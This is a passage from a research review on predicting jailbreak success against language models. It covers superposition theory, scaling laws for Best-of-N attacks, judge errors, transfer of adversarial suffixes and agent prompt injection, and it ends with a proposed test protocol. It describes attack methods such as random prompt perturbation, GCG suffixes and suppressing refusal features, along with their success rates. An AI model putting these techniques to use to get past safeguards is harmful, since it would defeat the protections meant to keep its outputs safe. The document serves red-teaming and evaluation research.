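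More seriously, wider layers did not make the image models safe. Shi and colleagues report that the models' robustness stayed low and roughly flat as the layer's width changed. In the small networks, by contrast, attacks disappeared once there was room for every class. So something other than overlap between the classes must make the wider image models vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues accept this possibility, since they claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that it causes every vulnerability.

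They also trained image models without a narrow layer and varied weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. Stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the models effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. So an ordinary training choice can bring a model closer to the theory's conditions.

Other studies disagree about how superposition relates to robustness. Shi and colleagues describe toy experiments by Gorton and Lewis in which adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. Bereska and colleagues counted features differently and found that the number can rise as a model becomes more robust.

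### What is missing for language models

Language models have the crowding the theory requires. Llama 3 8B, for example, scores more than 128,000 tokens from an internal state with 4,096 dimensions. But nobody seems to have used the overlaps between a language model's features to predict a jailbreak and then tested the prediction.

The closest experiment is in *Signal in the Noise*, by Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025). They used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into simpler features, to find pairs of features in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M that overlap despite having unrelated meanings. In one pair, one feature represents locations and the other represents data types in programming languages. They then began prompts for larger models with text that strongly activates one feature, to see whether words related to the other feature became more likely.

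The effects were small. On Llama-3.1-70B, words for locations entered the 30 most likely next tokens in 28.2% of cases after text with high interference, compared with 24.5% after random text. For numbers on Llama-3.1-8B, text with low interference worked slightly better than text with high interference (32.9% against 31.9%), the opposite of what the theory implies. Several other types of words showed no clear effect. Activation steering had much stronger effects, but an attacker who can only type prompts cannot use it.

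Applying the theory to jailbreaks would require knowing the relevant features. Researchers can read an image classifier's class directions from its final weights, but they have to estimate the feature directions in a language model's middle layers, for example with autoencoders. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions have barely moved from their random starting values score almost as well on several standard tests as fully trained ones. Each token also changes many features at once, so the theoretically best direction may not correspond to any text.

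A feature linked to refusal would be the obvious target. Shi and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a set of two-choice questions perfectly, but got only 48% right when the prompts expressed a harmful intention. Suppressing a single refusal feature, which required access to the model's activations, raised accuracy to 93%. To show that the superposition theory can predict attacks, researchers would have to use it to find harmless text that suppresses the same feature through interference, and then show that this text works better than other text of the same length.

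## Success rates under repeated attempts

An attacker who can't work out which text will suppress a refusal can change the request at random and keep trying. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) automates this approach. The program makes small random changes to a request, such as scrambling letters or switching capitals, and sends a new version each time until a judge flags a harmful reply or the attempts run out. With up to 10,000 attempts for each of 159 harmful requests, it succeeded on 89% of the requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sending each request once, unaltered, succeeded on 0.6% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

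Those models are long out of date. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested the safeguards of four newer models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but an attacker could break those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

Several researchers have tried to predict how Best-of-N's success rate grows with the number of attempts. Their toy models mostly leave out the transformer and treat each attempt as the toss of a biased coin.

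### Easy and hard prompts

If all prompts were equally hard, the share of prompts on which every attempt has failed would shrink by the same factor with each further attempt, as the formula in the first section implies.

When some prompts are easier to attack than others, the average success probability underestimates how many prompts will resist repeated attempts. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability 0.1 per attempt on half the prompts and 0.001 on the other half. After 100 attempts on each prompt, almost none of the easy prompts have resisted every attempt, but 90% of the hard ones have, so 45% of all prompts have. A calculation using the average probability, about 5%, would predict 0.6%.

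The curve flattens because hard prompts make up a growing share of those that remain. In this example the flattening eventually stops, since no prompt has a success rate below 0.001 per attempt. About 18% of prompts remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts, but only 0.002% after 10,000. The rival theories differ mainly in their assumptions about the hardest prompts.

### The power law and the Beta law

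Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the attack success rate (ASR):

−log(ASR) = a·N^(−b)

When the success rate is near 100%, the left side is almost equal to the share of prompts on which every attempt has failed. Every tenfold increase in attempts then reduces that share by the same factor. From the first 1,000 attempts, the researchers predicted the success rate on text after 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their forecasts were consistently too low for models on which the final success rate was high. The power laws for many-shot jailbreaks concern the number of examples in one prompt, not the number of attempts.

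Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained where the power law comes from. They confirmed that failure on each prompt declines exponentially, as the coin-toss model implies. They proved that the average failure rate across prompts follows a power law with exponent b if the density of prompts with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. For example, if the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after N attempts is 1/(N + 1), so b = 1. A smaller b means more prompts are nearly impossible to break.

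This also explains the exception of Llama 3 8B, on which success rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that attacks succeeded on every prompt within the permitted attempts, so there was no long tail of very hard prompts. But the theorem does not explain why prompt difficulty should follow the distribution that produces a power law. The same power law appears when language models make repeated attempts at mathematics problems, so it reveals little about safety training in particular.

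Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume a specific distribution, the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1). It is a common choice for unknown probabilities because it makes the algebra easy. For large N, the share of prompts that survive is then approximately

Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) · N^(−α)

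where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. To make a forecast, the researchers measure the share that survives n attempts and multiply it by (n/N)^α. If α is 0.4 and 40% of prompts survive 100 attempts, about 16% should survive 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this with three attacks, two judges and two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Using 100 attempts per prompt, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method was off by 12.0 points, but it is a weak baseline because it assumes that if the first 100 attempts on a prompt fail, all later ones will too. The Beta forecasts were too low in nine of the twelve combinations, so a developer who relied on them would usually have slightly underestimated the attacker's success rate.

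The best attack also changed with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text worked less well than suffixes written by a specially trained model when the attacker had one attempt, but better from 15 attempts on. The Beta law can describe this reversal if α is fitted separately for each attack, but it did not predict it, because the reversal had already happened within the 100 attempts used for the fit.

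### The spin-glass model

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, allow for the possibility that even the safest prompt has some minimum chance of failing. They count repeated replies to a prompt, which may include an adversarial suffix. The share of prompts that survive N replies is approximately

C·N^(−ν)·e^(−μN)

Here μ depends on the safest prompt's chance of producing an unsafe reply, and ν on how many prompts are almost as safe. If μ is zero, this is a power law. If the safest prompt's chance is 0.1%, μ is about 0.001, and the exponential factor alone cuts the number of survivors about 8,000-fold between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts.

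To explain why an attack might create such a minimum, the researchers use a spin glass, a physicist's model of a magnet whose parts interact in random and conflicting ways. Here, a reply is a string of +1s and −1s. The prompt sets random interactions among these values, making some strings much more likely than others. The likely strings form clusters, and the researchers label the most heavily weighted clusters unsafe. An adversarial suffix acts like a magnetic field that pulls replies towards the unsafe clusters. A weak field leaves some prompts almost perfectly safe and produces a power law, while a strong one gives every prompt a noticeable chance of failure. In the abstract of *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, short adversarial texts correspond to weak fields and long ones to strong fields.

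The researchers report qualitatively consistent behaviour in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Under attack, survival fell much faster than a power law on Llama-3.2-3B but stayed close to one on a stronger OpenAI model. They conclude that the shape of the curve depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. The theory includes no method for measuring either strength in advance, so a developer can't use it to predict which curve a new attack will follow.

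### The trap model

*Escaping Alignment*, by Marco Biroli, also borrows from physics. In a glass, particles sit in traps of different depths and escape by chance, more easily when the material is warm. In Biroli's model, a reply has to cross a barrier between safe and unsafe text. For one variation of one prompt, the probability of an unsafe reply is

p = e^(−α − η/T)

with a maximum of 1. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. Each prompt has its own fixed barrier α. Each variation adds a random barrier η, which follows an exponential distribution with a rate β that also depends on the prompt. Across prompts, α and the logarithm of β follow normal distributions. Their two averages, two spreads and one correlation are the model's five parameters. (The α and β of the Beta law are different quantities.)

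If the attacker takes one reply per variation, only each prompt's average success probability matters. Let E be minus the logarithm of that average. The share of prompts that survive N attempts is then approximately the average, over all prompts, of

e^(−N·e^(−E))

In the trap model, E is roughly normal, so extremely hard prompts are rarer than under the Beta law. The share of prompts that survive therefore falls by a larger factor with each successive tenfold increase in attempts. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time on the median prompt and 0.14% of the time on a prompt one standard deviation harder, about 41% of prompts survive 100 attempts, 11% survive 1,000 and 1.1% survive 10,000. A power law that matched the first two figures would give 2.9% for the third.

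This could explain why the earlier forecasts tended to be too low. Hughes and colleagues also noticed that success against GPT-4o rose slightly faster than their power law predicted. However, a small set of prompts can cause the same deviation, because the flattening stops once only the hardest prompt is left.

### Forecasts up to 10,000 attempts

Biroli fitted the model to five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The long-range test covered only two of them, the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 400 prompts each. Biroli fitted the model on 100 variations of each prompt, then ran a separate attack with 10,000.

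The table shows the average error in the base-10 logarithm of the share of prompts that survived, for attacks with more than 100 variations. Two language models, Granite and the HarmBench classifier, judged the replies. In the rows marked "both", a reply counted as harmful only if both models classified it as harmful.

| Model and judge | Trap model | Beta law | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Granite | 0.09 | 0.22 | 1.30 |
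| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, both | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Granite | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

An error of 0.09 means the forecast was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2, while errors of 0.22 and 0.29 correspond to factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. The trap model was the most accurate in every row.

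It also did well on prompts left out of the fit. When Biroli fitted its parameters on a random half of the prompts, its error on the other half was 0.02 to 0.07 under the two stricter judging methods, compared with 0.11 to 0.21 for the Beta law. With Granite as judge, the error was 0.10 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.46 on Qwen2.5-3B, where one or two prompts determined the end of the curve. The Beta law had a larger error in both cases.

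The slope of the curve is further evidence against a fixed power law. On Qwen2.5-7B, judged by HarmBench, the exponent rose steadily from 0.13 at 30 variations to 0.65 at 3,000. The trap model's fit gave 0.13 and 0.63 at those points. No single prompt dominated the surviving prompts in this range, so the rise is not just an effect of the hardest prompt.

Biroli collected 300 replies to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 replies per prompt, to forecast an attack that used 10,000. A developer who wanted only the forecast could have run the attack itself with a third as many replies. Feng and colleagues tested a forecast from 100 attempts to 1,000, which was closer to how developers would use such a law.

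The result also depends on the fitting method. An earlier version of Biroli's paper used a method that dropped the prompts that matter most in a long attack, those with very few successes. With that method, the trap model did worse than the Beta law when both judges had to agree (0.17 against 0.10 on Qwen2.5-3B, and 0.22 against 0.15 on Qwen2.5-7B).

The attack in this test also differed slightly from Best-of-N, because Biroli mostly added random noise to the prompt's embeddings, which requires access to the model's internals. A check that used random changes to the text instead, on one model and 100 prompts, reproduced the success rates with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, but it stopped at 100 variations.

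Most importantly, these forecasts barely test the physics. When each variation gets one reply, the traps affect the result only through each prompt's average success probability. Assuming that these averages follow a log-normal distribution would give nearly the same forecasts without modeling barriers.

### Temperature and barriers

The formula for temperature (T) is a better test of the physical picture because T affects only one of the two barriers. If α = 2 and η = 1, the probability of an unsafe reply is 5% at T = 1 and 1.8% at T = 0.5. If T affected both barriers, the probability at T = 0.5 would be 0.25%.

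Biroli used data from Qwen2.5-3B at temperature 1 to predict the model's success rates at four other temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5. The errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of the variant of the same theory in which temperature affects both barriers. These predictions were for conditions outside the fit, but they covered only one small model and 100 prompts, and that variant was the only competitor.

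A second set of experiments looked for the barrier inside the model. For each variation, a probe estimated η from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its reply. In the three instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, the probe explained 67–76% of the differences between variations of the same prompt. It explained only 19% in Gemma, where, according to the fitted theory, the variations have little influence.

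Biroli then changed the noise in the direction that should lower the barrier, without making the noise larger. On 30 prompts, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 5.6% to 16.4%. A change in the opposite direction reduced it to 2.2%, and random changes had almost no effect. These figures exclude a few cases in which the change put the model into an abnormal state where Granite flagged most replies. If they were included, the opposite change would no longer reduce the rate.

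The effect weakened as the temperature rose, but by less than the theory implies. Halving the temperature should double the effect on the logarithm of p, but the measured effect grew by about a third. So each variation does seem to have a property that influences the outcome and that researchers can measure in advance, but it doesn't behave exactly like a barrier in a glass.

### Does the decline become exponential?

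Biroli disputes Halder and colleagues' interpretation of the exponential decline. Any finite set of prompts has a hardest one, and once attacks have succeeded on the rest, the curve depends only on that prompt and falls exponentially, as in the example with two kinds of prompts. On Qwen2.5-3B, with Granite as the judge, the exponential decline began after about 100 variations. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the prompts, it began later in larger subsets, which suggests that the change to exponential decline came from the size of the set.

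This explains Biroli's data well, but Biroli did not reanalyse the data of Halder and colleagues, in which the same prompts produced a power law without a suffix and an exponential decline with one. That difference does not settle the matter, because a stronger attack also makes the hardest prompt easier, so the exponential decline should start sooner under either explanation. Running one attack on ever larger sets of prompts could separate the two. If the start of the decline kept moving later, Biroli would be right, and if it stopped moving, there would be a true minimum. Halder and colleagues published a summary of their work in June 2026, before Biroli's paper appeared, and do not seem to have replied since.

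A judge that wrongly flags a small share of harmless replies can also create a minimum, because every prompt will eventually count as broken. For the 20 hardest prompts, Biroli checked 97 replies that only Granite had flagged and found that two were harmful. Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of replies to these prompts. At that rate, a prompt that never produced a harmful reply would still count as broken within about 70 attempts on average. With the stricter HarmBench classifier as judge, the exponential decline had not begun by 10,000 variations. Halder and colleagues used Mistral-7B as their judge, so a human check of their hardest prompts would be useful.

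### Disagreement between judges

Granite also misjudged replies to easier prompts. It flagged 4.4% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies as unsafe, while HarmBench flagged 0.3% of the same replies. In a blind check of 500 replies by hand, weighted to match the full attack, only 14% of the replies Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those HarmBench flagged. But HarmBench missed more harmful replies. Of those that at least one judge caught, Granite flagged 85% and HarmBench 30%.

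The two judges together may have missed most of the harmful replies. Of 96 replies that neither had flagged, three were harmful. If that share held for all 3.8 million unflagged replies, the judges missed about 120,000 harmful ones, roughly four times as many as they caught. An estimate based on three replies is very uncertain, but even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval exceeds the number caught.

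The shape of the success curve depends less on the choice of judge than its level does. The trap model's forecasts remained accurate with either judge, but the median prompt's success probability per attempt on Qwen2.5-3B was about 4.6% with Granite's labels and 0.15% with HarmBench's. The ranking of the two Qwen models also changed. Biroli describes the 7B model as safer, and its median prompt succeeded less often than the 3B model's with Granite's labels (1.2% against 4.6%), but more often with HarmBench's (0.23% against 0.15%).

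Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged reply by hand, which removes false alarms but causes another problem. Their program stopped working on a request as soon as the judge flagged a reply. If the flag turned out to be wrong, they recorded a failure, even though further attempts might have succeeded. They think this is why the success rates for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 seemed to level off. (The next section covers how researchers should choose and check judges.)

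### What the forecasts need

All four laws have to be fitted to attacks on the model being studied, so a developer can't use them to predict how a new model will perform before anyone has attacked it. The fitted values also depend on the attack. When Biroli doubled the strength of the noise on Qwen2.5-3B, the median prompt's success probability rose from about 0.1% to 5%. The laws don't predict what a change in safety training will do, either. Instruction tuning of Qwen2.5-7B cut the median prompt's success probability from about 49% to 1.2%, but Biroli leaves open how training determines the parameters.

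The laws also assume that attempts on the same prompt are independent. Many attacks, including GCG and PAIR, learn from earlier attempts, and Biroli says that the trap model does not describe them. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits the success rates of some of these attacks with a curve that rises with the attacker's computing power and then levels off. Like the other laws, this curve needs data from the attack first.

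Attackers can save a lot of computation if their attempts are not independent. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, kept the prompt fixed and selected replies for variety over several rounds. They matched the success rate of large-scale independent sampling with 8–29% of the computation. A developer who used a Best-of-N forecast to estimate the computation needed for a successful attack could therefore set the figure several times too high.

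## How to test whether a toy model predicts attacks

Anyone can run an attack to check a forecast of how many prompts will survive 10,000 attempts. Claims about how an attack works or which attacks work best are harder to check, and researchers have tested them in very different ways. Eight standards would make the results easier to trust and compare.

1. State the grade of prediction, and what result would refute it, before the test. Otherwise almost any result can pass for support. In the logic experiments, attention suppression joined the theory only after an optimiser had found it.
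2. Try the theory's own attack on the real model, or say that the study only looks for a resemblance. A derived attack can fail, as Anwar and colleagues' did on GPT-2-style transformers.
3. Compare the theory with rival formulas and simple baselines, because many curves fit the same data. Fu and colleagues did not compare their square root with a logarithm, which fits the Vicuna-13B results equally well.
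4. Test on models, training runs, attacks and prompts that played no part in building the theory, since a good fit may not extend beyond them. Biroli's trap model did well on held-out prompts, but its longest forecasts covered only two models from one family.
5. Change the proposed mechanism and see whether the attack responds as predicted, because a correlation may have another cause. Bigelow and colleagues did this by steering a model's activations.
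6. Check the judge against human labels for each model and attack, because its errors can differ between them. Biroli's check found that most of one judge's flags were false alarms.
7. Let attackers adapt to any defence the theory recommends, as real attackers will. Fu and colleagues tested their adversarial training only with published attacks, which nobody had designed to get around it.
8. Report failed transfers, or readers will see only the successes. Xue and colleagues reported that their derived suffix for state coercion failed even on a small trained reasoner.

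### The baseline of a similar real model

The strongest baseline for a toy model is usually another language model. To guess which attacks will work on a new model, a developer can run them on a similar one and assume that the results carry over. This takes no theory, so a toy model helps with forecasting only if it predicts better than this baseline or adds information that the baseline lacks.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such results carry over. The researchers took 75 pre-trained models with one billion parameters, three for each of 25 sets of training data. The three differed only in their random seed. The researchers then made two versions of each model by running the same safety training with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. They measured how often each failed to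 refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts and corrected the correlations for sampling noise.

| What two models share, besides architecture and safety training | Correlation across prompts | Chance that an attack's lead of 10–20 points reverses |
|---|---|---|
| The same pre-training run | 0.984 | 2.2% |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 26.6% |

In pairs of models from the same training run, the attack template that worked best on one model, out of 91, also worked best on the other 67% of the time. For pairs from separate runs on the same data, this happened only 27% of the time. Reusing the seed hardly helped, because tiny differences in how the hardware carries out the calculations can change the course of training. Models from repeated runs with the same seed correlated at 0.844.

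A toy model is unlikely to predict attack results better than results from another model built on the same pre-trained base. It has a better chance, though not a large one, against results from a separate training run. A toy model contains no information about the random variation in a particular run, so at best it can predict what different runs have in common. If the rest varies independently between runs, a correlation of 0.811 between the results of two runs implies that a perfect prediction of the common part would correlate with each at √0.811, or about 0.90. These figures come from small models, and nobody has repeated the experiment on models as large as commercial ones.

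### Transfer of individual attacks

Results for particular adversarial strings are less encouraging. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found inconsistent transfer among 13 open models, although Zou and colleagues had described their suffixes as universal and transferable in 2023. Models whose safety training used preference optimization were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with strings built directly against them.

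*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) studied instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as emails. It used GCG to build attacks against Qwen3-4B and kept tasks on which the attacks had worked at least some of the time. On that model, attacks built for a single task succeeded 61% of the time, and attacks built for many tasks succeeded 48% of the time. On the larger Qwen3-32B, the rates were 25% and 36%. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since superseded, both rates were below 2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at up to 7.7%.

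The choice of comparison model therefore matters a lot. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, a 2025 paper, reports that a jailbreak's strength on one model better predicts its success on another when the two represent ordinary prompts in similar ways. But transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other, which similarity alone can't explain because it is the same in both directions. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found that suffixes built against a Llama model worked better on a less robust Qwen model than suffixes built against the Qwen model worked on the Llama model.

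Ball and colleagues also looked for properties that predict transfer, using 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. The best predictors involved a direction in the model's activations associated with refusal. Suffixes transferred more when they pushed the activations further from that direction, and when the request had activated it less to begin with. Similarity in meaning between two requests was a weak predictor. Ball and colleagues then modified existing attacks to exploit these findings, and success rates rose, which is stronger evidence than the correlations alone. A toy model used to rank suffixes should have to predict transfer better than these measurements do, too.

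### Predicting how vulnerable a new model is

In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) predict a model's overall attack success rate by comparing its replies with those of other models. They send the model a few prompts, turn its replies into embeddings, and use these to place it on a map where models with similar replies are close together. They then use the map to estimate its success rate from the rates of models already tested. Harmless prompts worked about as well as a typical category of harmful prompts.

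The test used 79 models, split at random into 50 for fitting and 29 for testing, and the split was repeated 200 times. The baselines were the average of all the fitted models, the average for the same provider, the new model's own success rate on the few prompts, and a Rasch model. The Rasch model is a standard method from educational testing that allows for some prompts being harder than others. With five prompts, a combination of the map, the Rasch model and direct measurement was off by 10.8 percentage points on average, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model alone.

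Adding the map to direct measurement reduced the error by about 5 points with five prompts, but by 0.3 points or less with 50. So a developer who can send 50 attack prompts gains little from any indirect method. The random splits also made the task easier, since the models used for fitting often included close relatives of the test model. The method predicts how vulnerable a model is overall, not which attacks will work best on it.

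### Fair comparisons between attacks

Resending the unmodified request is a useful baseline, because some apparently sophisticated attacks barely beat it. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Other researchers, using a different judge, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model and below 60% for most of the others. A random control is also useful. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient with random choices of tokens, the success rate on two groups of tasks was about 33%, compared with 25% for the original.

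The judge can distort comparisons even if it is equally accurate on every model. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate is on average

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge flags and FPR is the share of failures that it flags by mistake. Suppose that α is 50% for two models. If the judge's TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% on one model and 90% and 30% on the other, the measured rates are 46% and 60%, although the judge is 80% accurate on both.

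*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four judges of replies to attacks against 6,642 human labels and found them only slightly better than chance on average. In one comparison, correcting for false alarms moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. However, people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, so the test left out most plain refusals, which are easy to classify. By contrast, Ball and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people 98.65% of the time.

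### Attackers who adapt

A defence based on a theory also needs to be tested against attackers who know about it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Attackers who adapted to each defence fully or largely overcame all 12, usually with success rates above 90%. One of the 12 was Circuit Breakers, which had stopped most GCG attacks in Fu and colleagues' tests on Mistral-7B.

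Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust, only show that strong attempts to break it failed. A theory could still usefully predict how much stronger an adapted attack has to be to succeed, as Guardieiro and colleagues' formula does for their one-layer reasoner.

### Explanation without forecasting

Some philosophers would say that prediction is the wrong test for a toy model. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, argue that toy models are meant to give scientists understanding. Some show only how a phenomenon could come about. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, notes that toy models can be useful without accurately matching their targets, and *Talk about toy models* argues that they can be important without representing anything.

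The hijacking theorem is defensible on these grounds because it shows how a single example could control a model's answer, but it gives developers no reason to expect the attack to work on a product. Different toy models can also explain the same attack in incompatible ways, as the Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts of many-shot jailbreaking do, and deciding between them requires experiments on real models.

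An older argument from biology suggests that toy models can help produce those experiments. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) argues that no manageable model can maximise generality, realism and precision at once. Because every model leaves things out, Levins judged models by whether they generate good testable hypotheses. The letter-counting model of Jain and colleagues did well by this measure, since it suggested a comparison that later researchers made with much larger models.

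Levins also proposed a check that theorists can make before testing a real model. They should study the problem with several models that simplify it in different ways and trust the results on which all of them agree. As he put it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." One of his examples of a result that fails this check is that faster-growing populations are smaller on average. It follows from a standard equation, but adding one term for outside predators can reverse it. The hijacking theorem's claim that an attacker can force any number also fails the check, because it no longer holds once normalisation caps the output.

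*A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (Orzack and Sober, 1993) challenged Levins's account, while *Strategies of model building in population genetics* defends agreement between models with different simplifications as close to confirmation. For transformers, the value of such agreement depends largely on whether the simplifications are independent. The logic and regression models both leave out layer normalisation, so their agreement on anything it affects would be weak evidence.

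### A worked test

Suppose that a toy model implies a ranking of ten known families of attack, such as adversarial suffixes, role-play and translation, from most to least successful. Its author wants to test the ranking on six language models on which nobody has yet tried these attacks. Before starting, the author publishes a dated record of:

- the predicted ranking for each model, and any measurements of the model that went into it
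- the six models, each from a different developer, with their versions and settings
- 200 harmful requests, the same for every attack, with a limit of 100 queries per request
- the exact version of each attack, tuned on a practice model that is not one of the six
- the judge, and the plan for checking it
- the baseline, and the results that would count against the theory

The baseline prediction for each of the six models is how the same ten attacks rank when run on the most similar model available. Similarity is judged by the models' replies to harmless prompts.

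After each attack has used up its queries, the author scores one reply per request, so that attacks which produce many replies don't get extra chances to trigger a false alarm. For each of the 60 combinations of attack and model, people then label 50 replies that the judge flagged and 50 that it didn't, or every reply in a group that has fewer than 50. This takes up to 6,000 labels, slightly fewer than *A Coin Flip for Safety* used. If the judge flags 30% of replies, and people find that 60% of the flagged replies and 5% of the others are harmful, the corrected success rate is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 5%, or 21.5%.

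The author ranks the attacks by corrected success rate and compares this ranking with each prediction using Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an attack's predicted and measured ranks, and n is the number of attacks. With ten attacks, this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/165. A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Here is an invented result for one model:

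| Attack | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Theory | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Similar model | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 24 for the theory and 22 for the similar model, so the correlations are 0.85 and 0.87. On this model, a developer would have done slightly better using the similar model's ranking than the theory's. The theory still did much better than chance, since a random ranking would reach 0.56 only about 5% of the time.

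The measured ranking is uncertain. With 200 requests, a success rate has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, before counting any judge error, so attacks a few points apart can easily end up in the wrong order. The author can check how stable the ranking is by ranking the attacks separately on each half of the requests and correlating the two rankings. If nearly every attack fails on a model, there is no ranking to predict, and the author should replace that model with the next one on a reserve list prepared in advance.

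The author then averages the theory's correlations over the six models. To see what chance alone would produce, the author shuffles the attack names in the theory's predictions many times, using the same shuffle for all six models each time. Shuffling separately for each model would count one lucky ranking as six independent successes. If the real average does not exceed 95% of the shuffled averages, the test does not support the theory's ranking.

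Beating the similar-model baseline is harder than beating chance. If the theory and the baseline were equally good, and the six comparisons were independent, the theory would win all six about 1.6% of the time and at least five about 11% of the time. So six wins would be good evidence that the theory adds something, while five would justify a test on more models. If the theory beats chance but not the baseline, averaging the two rankings might still beat the baseline alone, but that result should count only if the comparison was listed beforehand.

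The worst outcome for the theory would be a low correlation on models where the baseline has a high one. The order of the attacks would then be predictable, but the theory would not capture what determines it.
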